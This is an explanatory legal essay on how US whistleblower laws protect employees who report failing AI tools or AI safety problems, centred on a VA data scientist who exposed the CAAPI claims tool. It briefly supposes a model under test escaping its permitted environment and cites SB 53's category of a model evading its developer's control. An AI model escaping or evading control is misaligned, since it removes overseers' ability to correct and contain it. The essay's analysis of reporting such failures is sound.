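Veterans can wait months for the VA to decide their claims for disability benefits. In October 2020 the VA took on more data scientists to expand its use of machine learning on claims, according to *VA using machine learning to deliver veterans benefits faster* by Presidential Innovation Fellows, a programme that places technologists in federal agencies. One fellow who joined that month had the job of shortening the wait.

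Santiago (2026), in *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool*, describes the VA's solution, a tool called CAAPI (Claims Attribute Application Programming Interface). Its supporters said it would take three to five days off each decision and save $1.5 million in direct labour costs. The fellow tested it and found it made wrong predictions. In March 2021 he told his supervisor that the claimed gains "were not tethered to the truth".

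He then analysed 716,000 claims and found that CAAPI was slowing them down by five days on average, and by nine weeks when the submission was complicated. In April he described the problems in a blog post that the VA approved. The department then repackaged CAAPI as a new version and put it back into service without changing the classifier, the model that made the predictions. In May he took the matter to the chief technology officer.

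In July the VA withdrew the tool because its model probably did not reduce waiting times. The day before, the chief technology officer had recommended ending the fellow's contract. The VA removed the fellow on 7 July 2021, when his performance rating was "Fully Successful".

GSA's *Using AI to reduce Veteran wait time for benefits claims* gives a more favourable account, crediting a VA machine-learning tool, apparently the same one, with processing more than 400,000 claims without human intervention. Both accounts could be accurate, because a tool can sort a claim in seconds and still lengthen the wait if somebody has to correct its mistake later. Whether a manager thinks the programme is going well or wants to stop it will therefore depend on whether they count automated claims or days. The fellow counted days, which mattered most because the VA had justified the tool by the days it would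 save.

### What counts as gross mismanagement

The MSPB has long defined gross mismanagement as a management action or inaction that creates a substantial risk of significant adverse impact on the agency's ability to accomplish its mission. In *White v. Department of the Air Force* (2004), the Federal Circuit added that when an employee criticises a lawful policy, the error must be so serious that it is "not debatable among reasonable people". This test applies to gross mismanagement, although the board was wrong to apply it to Teresa Chambers's report of danger.

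White's dispute with the Air Force also produced the test for reasonable belief, in the 1999 decision *Lachance v. White*. White worked on education programmes and criticised the Air Force's standards for colleges teaching on its bases as too burdensome. The court held in 2004 that this was not a protected disclosure. Strict standards might drive colleges away but might also improve the teaching, so a sensible official could have chosen or rejected them.

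The VA fellow's disclosure differed because he shared the department's goal of faster decisions and had evidence that the tool made them slower. The department put the tool back into service with the same classifier. Santiago reports that the Federal Circuit found his disclosures "detailed and facially well-supported". The court held that using the unmodified tool on live claims could plausibly be an error beyond reasonable debate, because the VA processes more than 1.5 million claims a year.

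That last figure helps explain why a five-day delay could be so serious. If every claim took five days longer, veterans would together wait an extra 7.5 million days a year. CAAPI may not have handled every claim, so the real total could have been much lower. Still, a small harm to very many people can threaten an agency's mission. This calculation is also more reliable than the one for a rare biological attack, because the delays were already happening.

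Section 4712 and Part 708 do not contain the WPA's exclusion for communications about lawful policy decisions. This gives contractor employees only a limited advantage, because the definition of gross mismanagement already excludes debatable decisions. An employee who merely prefers another vendor's model would lose under all three laws.

The "not debatable" standard is in some tension with the reasonable-belief test. The employee has to show only that an observer could conclude that no reasonable person would defend what the managers did. An employer can therefore call a respectable witness to defend them and argue that the matter is obviously debatable.

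Whether an employee's belief is reasonable is best judged on the facts she knew or could readily have learned. Suppose managers had a second study showing that a tool worked, but kept it from an employee who was criticising them. Their decision about the tool might be defensible, but she could still reasonably believe that it wasn't. Her claim would be much weaker if they had sent her the study and she had ignored it.

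### Disagreement, or a detailed report of failure?

Nine months earlier, the same court had rejected a claim of gross mismanagement in the VA's benefits work. The Kulkarnis, the two doctors who gave medical opinions on disability claims, had complained of both gross mismanagement and danger. They argued that their allegations must have some substance because a lawyer at the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisals against federal employees, had suggested that they had a "compelling argument". The Federal Circuit rejected that argument.

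The doctors and the fellow were at the same stage of litigation, but the fellow could say which tool was failing, how many claims he had examined and how much time had been lost. The doctors' complaints were broader and harder to assess without particular cases, and an official's encouragement did not make up for the missing facts.

Another VA employee's claim failed in a similar way in *Gomez v. DVA* (2026). An administrative judge called the allegations "vague" and said they merely presented a "disagreement" with a discretionary management decision. The MSPB agreed that it had no jurisdiction over that claim.

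An employee at a contractor could easily make the same mistake with AI. Representative Nikki Budzinski said in July 2026 that some VA employees had reported claims technologies producing incorrect information (Robles, 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). That is a useful lead for a member of Congress, but "the AI is producing incorrect information" would be a weak whistleblower disclosure, since every system that reads large numbers of documents makes some errors. The employee would need to say how often the system was wrong, what happened to the claims, and what managers did when they found out.

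### What the fellow has not yet proved

The MSPB had dismissed the fellow's appeal for lack of jurisdiction, so the Federal Circuit decided only whether he had alleged enough to continue. At this stage, an employee must make a non-frivolous allegation, which *Yomi v. MSPB* (Fed. Cir. 2025) defines as "an assertion that, if proven, could establish the matter at issue". The court did not find that the VA had grossly mismanaged CAAPI or that it had removed the fellow because he complained.

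He could still lose on the first point. In *Herman v. DOJ* (2026), which is separate from the 1999 *Herman* case on remote dangers, an employee's allegations survived dismissal, but the board later found that he had made no protected disclosure. The Federal Circuit held that the earlier ruling in his favour did not prevent the board from finding this, including on his claims of gross mismanagement and abuse of authority.

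At a hearing, the VA might argue that the claims it sent through CAAPI were unusually difficult and would have taken longer even if the tool had worked. The fellow's sample of 716,000 claims makes a chance result unlikely, but it does not correct for differences in difficulty. He would need to show that he compared similar claims or accounted for the differences. The VA's own conclusion in July that the model probably did not reduce waiting times would help him, although failing to save time is a less serious fault than adding five days.

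The approved blog post could help him because it suggests that officials thought his criticism was respectable enough to publish. But the VA could argue that a department determined to silence him would not have let him publish it.

Although the VA decision arose under the WPA, it should be persuasive in contractor cases because both laws use the words "gross mismanagement". In *Hessami v. MSPB* (2020), the Federal Circuit required the board to take an employee's factual allegations as true and ask whether they state a plausible claim. A district court asks much the same question when a contractor moves to dismiss a lawsuit. An employee with a similar account of a failing AI tool could therefore cite the VA decision in opposing that motion.

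According to Santiago, one judge agreed with the result but wrote separately to say that it should not discourage experiments aimed at the VA's backlog. This concern is fair, because many useful tools perform badly at first, and managers might stop experimenting if they feared that every failed trial would become a legal case. The same judge observed that the VA "appears to have been unresponsive to reasonable attempts" to raise concerns.

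Those two remarks suggest a sensible boundary between experimentation and gross mismanagement. Managers are experimenting if they try a tool on old claims, or on a small share of new ones, and stop or change it when the results are bad. They are no longer learning much if they find out that the model fails and then put it back on live claims unchanged. An employee would therefore have a weak case if she reported only that a pilot had gone badly, and a much better one if she reported that managers knew the model had failed and returned it to live claims anyway.

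### The failing tool in the sixth warning

The sixth warning is slightly stronger than the fellow's in one respect. The managers' own tests showed the failure, so they can't easily say that they distrusted the person who produced the results. But the warning leaves out what the tool does and what "fails" means.

Suppose a national laboratory uses an AI tool to read staff reports about broken equipment and mark the urgent ones. In the laboratory's own test, clerks missed 6 of 120 urgent reports (5%) and the tool missed 30 (25%). Managers receive the results in March, assign the clerks to other work, and leave the tool running by itself until July. An employee reports this, attaches the test results, and loses her job.

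She has a strong case under Part 708. The tool is meant to find urgent reports, but it misses five times as many as the people it replaced, and managers could return to the old method at little cost. This seriously affects the laboratory's work because people may keep using equipment that someone has already reported as broken. She might also be able to show a danger to employees, but she does not have to estimate the likelihood of injury to show gross mismanagement. If she used Section 4712 instead, the laboratory's operating contract should provide the required link to a federal contract.

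A few changes to the example would make the decision debatable:

- The clerks remain in place and read everything that the tool marks as routine. The laboratory may be wasting some effort, but it will find most of the urgent reports.
- The tool fails because managers had set a target of 99%, and it finds 97% of urgent reports while the clerks find 95%. Keeping it would be quite reasonable, even though it failed the test.
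- Managers keep it for four days while they recall the clerks. An abrupt switch might cause more mistakes than a short delay.

The size of the operation matters too. If the tool only suggested meeting rooms to a dozen people, managers could ignore a 25% error rate for years and that would still be ordinary bad management. The employee should therefore describe both the tool's score and its effect on the work the agency is paying for.

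An employee who warns about a model's behaviour can also use this category. Suppose a model under test escapes its permitted environment, and managers understand how it happened but restart the test without closing the gap. The employee who reports the escape can then say that managers knew of a failure and repeated the conditions that caused it, much as the VA returned an unchanged classifier to service. OpenAI's leaders, by contrast, resumed testing in July 2026 without yet understanding what the early signs meant. That looks more like an ordinary mistake, and ordinary negligence is not gross mismanagement.

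### When nobody agrees on good safety practice

The department adopted the tool to save days, so the VA fellow could judge it by counting days, without any theory of AI safety. Safety work seldom has such a convenient measure. There is no settled standard for how long a developer should test a model, how many people should work on safety, or when an evaluator's objection should stop a release, so an employer can argue that almost any such decision is debatable.

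The legal test for gross mismanagement is based on the judgment of reasonable people and does not require a professional code. Requiring one would have the strange result of giving companies in a new field, where fewer people have agreed on how to manage well, more freedom to manage badly than companies in an old one. Even without a code, anyone can see that managers should not ignore the only test of a safeguard they rely on. The absence of a standard helps employers most when the dispute is about how much caution is enough.

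If a contractor planned six weeks of safety testing but released its model after two, that decision alone is probably debatable. The engineers may have found a faster way to run the same tests, or early results may have answered the important questions. An employee needs to explain what the company failed to learn by stopping early.

Statistics can help here. Suppose that the plan was meant to detect a dangerous failure that occurs once in every 100 runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is:

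- in 300 runs, 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%;
- in 50 runs, 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

If managers cut the test from 300 runs to 50, it would miss the failure it was designed to find more than half the time. This is much better evidence than a complaint that they rushed. A manager could still reply that the model would have little access to anything important and that staff would watch it closely after release, which might be enough to make the decision debatable.

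Managers would be harder to defend if they dropped one particular test because they expected the model to fail it. If the previous version had given detailed help with a pathogen, and they removed only the test that would show whether the new version still did, a disinterested observer could well conclude that no reasonable manager would do that. If the contract required the test, the employee could also report a violation, and would be wise to raise that first.

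**An understaffed safety team** is the hardest of the three cases for an employee. Deciding how many people to hire is a normal part of management, and almost every team thinks it needs more. A report that the company has 400 engineers improving its models and only eight working on safety may be alarming, but it does not show what safety work is going undone.

A whistleblower should describe the work that is not getting done. Suppose a contractor has promised an agency that a person will review every alert from the program that monitors its model. The program produces 500 alerts a day, but the three reviewers can read only 60 each, which leaves 320 unread. After 30 days, there are 9,600 unread alerts. If managers know this and keep the model running with no other check, they are running it without most of the review the contractor promised.

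Even then, they might have a reasonable defence if most alerts are trivial and the reviewers read the serious ones first. The employee would have to show that some of the unread alerts are serious, or that nobody can tell which ones are. Chambers succeeded on similar facts by connecting a shortage of officers to accidents on a particular road, but she relied on the danger category. An employee who can connect a shortage of reviewers to a likely injury should rely on that category too.

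In *White*, the Federal Circuit said that differences of opinion about the best approach to a problem do not amount to gross mismanagement. An evaluator who reports only that managers rejected her advice has described such a difference. Evaluators can be wrong, and managers have to be able to overrule their staff.

Her case depends on how good her evidence was and what contrary evidence the managers had. If they read her results, asked another team to repeat the tests and got a different answer, their decision is debatable even if she turns out to be right. It would be less debatable if they had no contrary evidence and gave no reason, especially if they later reproduced her results and carried on anyway. The VA fellow had a good case because his second, larger analysis agreed with his first, and the department did not change the classifier.

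Refusing to listen to an objection isn't gross mismanagement by itself, because the objection may have no merit. But if no record shows that managers looked at the evidence, they will find it difficult to persuade a judge that they weighed it carefully.

The shortened test is probably the easiest of these three cases to turn into a protected disclosure, because it can be compared with a written plan. An overruled evaluator may do as well if her data are strong. A complaint about staffing will usually fail unless it identifies a task that managers had to do and knowingly left undone. In all three cases, the company's own documents can replace the missing industry standard. Managers will struggle to argue that reasonable people disagree about whether a test is necessary if they wrote last year that releasing the model without it would be unacceptable. If they changed their minds for a good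 reason, they should be able to explain it.

### Waste and fraud

The MSPB defines gross waste as spending that is more than debatable and significantly out of proportion to the benefit the government could reasonably expect. The employee therefore needs to know roughly what the government paid and what it got. The VA fellow's analysis mainly showed delay, which fits mismanagement better. The amount of money wasted doesn't depend on how much harm a tool does, since a cheap tool can badly damage a programme and an expensive one can sit unused without harming anyone.

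The word "expect" matters for AI because agencies often buy systems before anyone knows whether they will work. Buying a system that later fails may have been a reasonable risk, but renewing the contract after the failure is harder to justify.

Forecasting systems are a good example because it can be hard for a buyer to tell whether they work. In November 2026, Federal News Network asked in *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands* whether a company had misled commands about its ability to predict global events. A question in a headline does not establish wrongdoing, so an employee of such a company would need to find out whether it had actually misled its customers.

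A hypothetical company charges a military command $6 million a year to predict serious unrest. Across 1,000 weekly forecasts for various countries, unrest occurs 50 times. The system issues 20 warnings and only one is right, so it raises 19 false alarms and misses 49 real events. Its other 932 forecasts are correct, so the company advertises "93% accuracy".

The figure is true, but always predicting "no unrest" would have been right in 950 cases, or 95%, which is slightly more accurate than the system. The system's warnings are also no better than chance, because one in 20 was right and unrest occurred in 5% of all cases. The command is paying $6 million a year for these forecasts.

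An engineer who reports this comparison has a good claim of gross waste, at least once the command has the results and is about to renew. She would rely on 10 U.S.C. 4701, the parallel statute for defence contractors, which covers gross waste of the department's funds. The company might answer that the system has other uses, such as summarising news for analysts. She should check whether the command uses those features and what they would cost separately before she calls the whole $6 million a waste.

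Whether it is also fraud depends on what the company knew and said. If its managers honestly thought 93% was impressive, they may merely have been incompetent. But if they had seen the 95% comparison and removed it from a presentation to the command, the employee could reasonably believe they meant to mislead the command. The accuracy of the 93% figure would not necessarily be a defence, because the Supreme Court held in *Escobar* that a half-truth that omits critical qualifying information can be a misrepresentation under the False Claims Act.

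A company can also use AI to commit a fraud that has nothing to do with selling AI. *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* (Robles, 2026) reports on an appeals board's finding in one such dispute. An employee who discovered that her company had used a chatbot to invent invoices could report them as she would any other false invoices, without having to discuss the model's reliability.

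## Can the right warning lose protection because of who hears it, or because it is secret or part of the job?

Teresa Chambers told a newspaper reporter about the accidents on the parkway, and the WPA protected her because it lets federal employees make most disclosures to anyone. If she had worked for a contractor, she would have lost simply because she told a reporter. Section 4712 and Part 708 protect only reports made to the recipients they list, and neither lists the press.

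### Who may receive the report

The table's recipients for Section 4712 come from *Title 41* of the U.S. Code, and those for Part 708 come from *Title 10* of the Code of Federal Regulations. The last column covers a separate Energy Department programme for classified disclosures, set up by the U.S. Code's *Whistleblower protection program*.

| Recipient | Section 4712 | Part 708 | Classified programme |
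|---|---|---|---|
| The employer | Only a manager or other employee responsible for investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct | Yes, and any higher-tier contractor | No |
| Federal officials | Those who oversee or manage the contract or grant at the relevant agency | DOE officials who manage programmes or enforce rules on contractors; others who oversee operations at a DOE site | Only offices that the Secretary of Energy designates |
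| Inspector general | Yes | DOE's, as a DOE official | DOE's |
| Congress | Any member, or a committee's representative | Any member | Members of the committee with primary oversight, and its cleared staff |
| Law enforcement | Authorised officials | Not listed | The FBI |
| Government Accountability Office, courts, grand juries | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Press, public, outside AI evaluators | No | No | No |

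The first row matters most to a tester, because her first report nearly always goes to a colleague. Part 708 requires only that she tell "the employer". Section 4712 is narrower, and its wording doesn't fit AI well. If she enters a finding in a bug tracker that only her fellow engineers read, the company could argue that she told nobody on section 4712's list, because the engineers' job is to repair models and a model's bad behaviour is not obviously "misconduct". She can avoid this argument by copying in a senior manager or the compliance office.

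Stephen Christopher did something similar as deputy project manager at TFE, a subcontractor that kept the records at a nuclear waste repository in New Mexico. In October 2019 he emailed the company's records manager, copying in TFE's president, to point out that nobody could show he had authority to destroy records. In December he complained to the Department of Energy's inspector general. He told his managers about the complaint on 8 January 2020, and they put him on leave the next day and dismissed him that month. The department's *In the Matter of Stephen Christopher* (2026) found in his favour under Section 4712 and treated both the president and the inspector general as permitted recipients.

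Christopher also said that he had raised the violations at a meeting with a federal records officer. That claim failed because the officer remembered only complaints about the records manager's competence, and Christopher conceded that he had not explained how the manager's conduct broke the regulations. An AI tester who tells a contracting officer only that a model "did badly on biology" runs the same risk, because a permitted recipient must receive the specific information that makes the report a disclosure.

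He had also complained to the National Archives, which regulates federal records. The Archives and the inspector general both referred the matter to the Department of Energy, whose assessment confirmed several of the problems. But when the department decided which of his reports were protected, it relied on the ones to the president and the inspector general. It did not rule on his report to the Archives, which is not on the statute's list of recipients.

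The AI testing body that the Commerce Department set up in 2023 may well be in that position. Its scientists might understand a warning about the pathogen information a model can provide better than most officials who manage contracts, but they do not normally oversee an Energy Department contract or a laboratory's operations. Under Section 4712, a Commerce scientist would count as an eligible recipient if Commerce had a contract with the tester's employer and had given the scientist a part in overseeing it. Otherwise the tester should also send the report to an inspector general, preferably before sending it to the scientist.

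Private evaluators such as METR are not on either list. Their own staff may also lack protection. Ganz and Koch (2026) make this point about people who look for risks from outside a company in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators. Section 4712 protects an evaluator's employees if the evaluator holds a federal subcontract, but not if it tests the model as a volunteer.

Ganz and Koch also call protection for public disclosures "unprecedented in the US". That fairly describes the contractor laws, but Chambers's case shows that it is too strong for federal employees. A contractor's employee who tells an inspector general and then a reporter keeps her protection for the first report. But the leak gives her employer a separate reason to dismiss her, and the employer will try to prove that it would have done so for the leak alone.

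### Work for the intelligence agencies

Section 4712's exclusion for staff of intelligence contractors depends on what the report is about and where the employee learned the information. The Energy Department as a whole is not an intelligence agency, but its Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence is part of the intelligence community, and the national laboratories work for that office and for other agencies. Coverage can therefore change from one project to the next. A tester on an ordinary biology project who finds that a model helps with a pathogen is covered by Section 4712, but a colleague who gets the same answer from the same model while working for an intelligence agency is not. The first tester could also lose protection if her report is about that agency's plan to use the model, because the report would then relate to the agency's activity.

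A separate law, 50 U.S.C. 3234, covers employees of intelligence contractors, including when they report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. But it protects disclosures to a shorter list of recipients, and it leaves enforcement to the President instead of letting the employee sue.

Part 708 contains no intelligence exclusion. A laboratory employee on an intelligence project at a DOE site can at least argue that it covers her, because her employer is a DOE contractor and the rule's coverage does not depend on which agency sponsored the project. The department's pending proposal to let Part 708 expire threatens these employees more than their colleagues, who would still have Section 4712.

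### Classified information

Most classified AI work at the laboratories is not intelligence work, but its secrecy can still limit an employee's protection. Section 4712 gives her no new right to disclose classified information. Part 708 goes further and bars her complaint entirely if she improperly disclosed classified "or sensitive" information in making her report. One careless attachment could therefore bar the whole complaint, including the parts that contained no secrets.

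Neither provision bars reports on any particular subject. A tester who uses a secure channel to give classified results to a cleared investigator who needs them has not disclosed anything improperly, and both laws should protect her as usual. The difficulty is finding a recipient who is both on the whistleblower list and authorized to receive the classified information.

Congress created a programme for this problem in 1999, for employees of the department and its contractors who are "engaged in the defense activities of the Department". Lawyers usually cite it as 42 U.S.C. 7239. Congress has since moved it twice, most recently in December 2025, and it is now 10 U.S.C. 6242. It protects classified or other information that the employee reasonably believes to be "direct and specific evidence" of one of these subjects:

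- "A violation of law or Federal regulation", which omits the broader word "rule" found in both contractor laws.
- "Gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, or abuse of authority", with no requirement of a link to a contract.
- "A false statement to Congress on an issue of material fact", which neither contractor law lists separately.

Danger to public health or safety is missing. Unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the omission, since the phrase had been in federal whistleblower law for two decades by 1999. The omission hurts AI researchers more than most people. Someone who finds a classified safety problem in a reactor can often cite a regulation that the operator has broken, but hardly any regulation limits the information about pathogens that a model may contain. The second sample warning, about a model that helps with a biological weapon, therefore depends heavily on the danger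 category.

The programme's word "direct" may also cause trouble. Transcripts in which a model explains how to make a pathogen more harmful are direct evidence of what the model does, but only indirect evidence that managers have run a project badly. An employee would therefore also need something like an email showing that the managers had read the transcripts.

She must also follow the programme's procedure, which makes her responsible for getting guidance from the department's inspector general before making the disclosure. The inspector general must tell her who may receive it and how to keep the information secure, and must act to protect her identity. The programme's security rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), also cover some nuclear information that the government controls but does not classify.

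### When raising problems is the job

Red-teamers routinely report a model's weaknesses. If a report annoys a manager, the company may say that the red-teamer was only doing her job, not whistleblowing. Ganz and Koch warn that US states do not consistently protect this "duty speech".

Federal employees once had the same problem. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Whistleblower Protections for Federal Employees*, which describes the law as of 2010, explains that someone who reported wrongdoing as part of her duties was protected only if she went outside normal channels. An inspector who gave her findings to her supervisor, as her job required, was not protected. Employees therefore had to argue about what their normal duties were. In the Federal Circuit's *Kahn v. Justice* (2008), a Drug Enforcement Administration employee first lost because his disclosures were part of his normal duties,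 then revived the case by alleging that they were not.

Congress ended that exclusion in 2012 but kept a special rule for some employees, which it revised in 2017. The rule now applies to federal employees whose "principal job function" is "to regularly investigate and disclose wrongdoing". The WPA can protect what they report in the normal course of their duties, but according to the Merit Systems Protection Board's decision in *Kim Farrington v. Department of Transportation*, they must show that the agency acted because of the disclosure and with an improper, retaliatory motive. Other employees need to show only that the disclosure was a contributing factor in the agency's action.

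The extra burden has a fairly sensible reason. The Office of Special Counsel explains in FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* that supervisors must be able to manage investigators' basic work. A supervisor should not face a retaliation case every time they send back a weak investigation.

The Office of Special Counsel argued for a narrow reading of the rule in *OSC Amicus Briefs Argue Against Additional Burden in Whistleblower Cases* (2016). It supported two employees, one who bought goods and services and one who taught. Both had reported wrongdoing at work, but neither had the job of investigating it, and the office said a general duty to report wrongdoing or ensure compliance is not enough to trigger the rule. The Merit Systems Protection Board later held that a judge was wrong to apply the rule to Anthony Salazar, because investigating wrongdoing was not his main job. In another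 case, the Board held that the rule applies only when a judge decides the merits, so an employee need not overcome it to get her case heard.

On that reading, a red-teamer in the civil service would usually not face the extra burden, because she investigates models, and a model's dangerous answers are a defect rather than wrongdoing. An auditor who checks whether AI contractors falsify their test results is much closer to the kind of employee Congress had in mind.

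The special rule appears in the WPA but in neither contractor law. Section 4712 takes its burdens of proof from a different provision, 5 U.S.C. 1221(e), so an employer that asks for proof of a retaliatory motive has no statutory text to rely on. The employer could ask a court to read an exclusion for job duties into Section 4712, as tribunals once did with the WPA. That would be odd, because Congress passed Section 4712 only weeks after rejecting that reading of the WPA.

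Decisions about Energy Department contractors support the same conclusion. TFE said that Christopher was responsible for checking that its operations followed the regulations. The Department of Energy treated this as a reason to think his belief was reasonable, and never discussed whether it barred protection. But TFE had filed no brief on that part of the case, so nobody had argued that it did. Under Part 708, OHA accepted reports from Addam Pack, a safety manager, about safety records, and from Jon Sharpe, who managed electrical safety, about wiring, though both reports seem to have been part of their jobs.

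A court case involving a national laboratory is also encouraging. Aleta Busselman, who worked at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, wrote an investigative report on the theft of $530,000 in government money. She alleged that Battelle, which runs the laboratory, removed her from her position after she refused to change findings that criticised management. Battelle argued that this did not qualify as a whistleblower case under the contractor law, but a federal judge refused to dismiss it (Associated Press, 2018).

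So a routine test report can be a protected disclosure under either contractor law, but most will not be. "The model refused 1,940 of 2,000 dangerous requests" is a measurement. It becomes a disclosure if the tester adds, for instance, that the other 60 responses included working instructions for a pathogen and that the public version has no filter.

A tester will probably find causation harder to prove. Because she files reports every week, she can easily show that her managers knew of the report and dismissed her soon afterwards. But the company can answer that it pays a dozen people to write critical reports and the other eleven still work there, which is good evidence that it does not punish criticism. She needs to show how her report was different, perhaps that managers had told her to soften it or that it was the only one she sent to the inspector general.

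### One classified warning, from the test room to Congress

Suppose a tester at a nuclear weapons laboratory is checking a model before it goes onto a classified network with 400 users. Using classified information about pathogens, she finds that the model gives accurate help with a biological weapon, and that nobody has installed the filter meant to block such answers. She works on the department's defence activities, not for an intelligence agency. Assume that what she reports is a substantial and specific danger.

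She first reports this on the classified network to her group leader and to the deputy director who handles misconduct, both of whom have the necessary clearance. Part 708 protects the report because she made it to her employer. Section 4712 protects it because the deputy director handles misconduct, and might not if she had told only her group leader. The classified programme does not apply because it does not cover reports to employers. If she had sent the transcripts by ordinary email, she would probably have lost the right to complain under Part 708, and the laboratory would have had a strong reason to discipline her.

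The managers read her report, reply that the filter can wait, and connect the model. She telephones the inspector general's office, says only that she has a classified matter to report, asks how to deliver it, and then hands over the logs in a secure room. This is her safest step because Section 4712 and Part 708 both list the inspector general as a recipient and cover reports of danger, and she has protected the secrets. The classified programme also lists the inspector general, but it doesn't protect a report of danger alone. She should therefore also report that managers knew the test results and went ahead without the filter, which she can present as gross mismanagement, and attach their reply as evidence.

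She needs that addition if the inspector general does nothing and she turns to Congress. Section 4712 lets her report a danger to any member, but gives her no right to pass on the classified transcripts. The classified programme lets her take the transcripts to the committee with primary oversight of the work, but does not cover reports of danger. If she has only a danger to report, neither law clearly covers reporting it to Congress with the transcripts as evidence.

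She could write an unclassified letter instead, but without the pathogen, the transcripts and the details of the network, she might be able to say little more than that a laboratory's computer system is unsafe. A tribunal could easily find that too vague. With the evidence of gross mismanagement, she can ask the inspector general which committee is the right one and show the transcripts to one of its members or cleared staff. The classified programme then protects her. Section 4712 should protect the report of danger in the same conversation, because she has a lawful way to share the secrets and a committee's representative is on the section's list of recipients.

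The choice of law also determines what she can do if the laboratory dismisses her. Under the classified programme, she complains to OHA's director, who investigates unless the complaint is frivolous, and the Secretary can order the laboratory to remedy the dismissal. If the laboratory refuses, the statute lets the Secretary go to court but does not expressly let her do so. Under Section 4712, OHA's director decides on the department's behalf after the inspector general has reported. Christopher waited more than six years for that decision, but she would not have to wait that long to take her case to a jury.

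## What do the new AI whistleblower laws and bills protect?

The laws that protected the tester at the weapons laboratory do not mention AI, but since 2025 legislators have been writing whistleblower rules that cover it explicitly. California's SB 53 is in force. The proposals in Congress are a bill, an amendment that would add nearly the same text to the annual defence bill, and a separate draft from two House members. None had become law by early December 2026.

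### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which gives AI developers safety duties, also added a whistleblower clause to the state's Labor Code. The clause protects an employee who reports that the developer has violated SB 53 or that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk".

That last phrase narrows the clause a great deal. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

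- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The rewritten warning about the robot arm should satisfy Part 708, but it would not qualify in California because an arm in one room cannot injure more than 50 people. A report that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice would not qualify either, even if the advice had hurt thousands of patients, because the injuries would not have come from a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues consider the federal wording much broader, because courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up.

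However, SB 53 may protect more warnings about rare disasters than the federal laws do. OHA would probably find a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people too improbable to qualify. California's definition requires only a "foreseeable and material" risk. Almost any disaster that large is improbable in a given year, so the clause would cover almost nothing if a judge also required the harm to be likely. The danger must still be "specific", so a general prediction about future models probably wouldn't be protected in California either.

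The clause covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An early version of the bill also covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An engineer who trains the model may have no protection under the clause, even if they are the first to notice a danger.

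The restriction matters less if the company has broken SB 53, because the engineer could report that violation under California's general whistleblower statute. If she found a danger but no broken rule, neither California law would protect her.

SB 53 protects reports to a fairly wide range of recipients, including the state attorney general, any federal authority, the employee's managers, and colleagues in covered jobs with authority to investigate or correct the problem. A scientist at the Commerce Department's AI testing body, who might not be a permitted recipient under Section 4712, would count as a federal authority. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem.

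SB 53's whistleblower clause will protect few people at the national laboratories because it binds "frontier developers", meaning those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A laboratory contractor that only uses or adapts a company's model would not normally qualify. The company that trained the model would, so a risk evaluator on its staff could be protected by both SB 53 and Section 4712 if the company also holds an Energy Department contract.

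### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which also regulate the largest AI developers, take effect at the start of 2027. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 has no whistleblower clause, although an earlier draft had one. The omission matters less because New York's general labour law already protects reports of danger.

Section 740 of that law covers an employee who reasonably believes that her employer's activity, policy or practice poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It also covers former employees and many independent contractors. The danger doesn't have to be catastrophic or involve a frontier model, and the worker doesn't need a job in risk assessment. She must generally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body, with exceptions that include some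 imminent and serious dangers.

Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among states, most of which protect only reports of legal violations. Illinois is now another exception, because its general Whistleblower Act has also covered reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety since January 2025. An employee in Illinois can therefore report a dangerous model without relying on SB 315.

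These general laws could reach more Energy Department contractor staff than SB 53 does, because they apply to ordinary employers. Brookhaven National Laboratory is in New York, and Argonne and Fermilab are in Illinois. But some federal sites are enclaves, where state laws passed after the federal government took control of the land often do not apply. A laboratory employee may want to check whether her site is an enclave before relying on state law.

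### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The AIWPA grew out of complaints about secrecy agreements at AI companies. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. That June, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI's chief executive the same year about its nondisclosure agreements, according to his office.

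Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025. It protects information about an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". An AI violation can be either of two things:

- "any violation of Federal law, including rules and regulations", that relates to the development, deployment or use of AI or happens in the course of it;
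- "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to "public safety, public health, or national security".

An AI security vulnerability is "any failure or lapse in security that could potentially allow" someone, including a foreign entity, to acquire "emerging artificial intelligence technology" by theft or other means. "Emerging" means roughly as good as, or better than, the state of the art at the time.

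The first kind of AI violation is broader than Section 4712 in that it requires no link to a federal contract. But it covers only federal law, so it would not protect an employee who reports a breach of SB 53, whereas Section 4712 might. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to extend it to state laws on AI. They work for two non-profits, one of which, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, supports insiders at AI companies.

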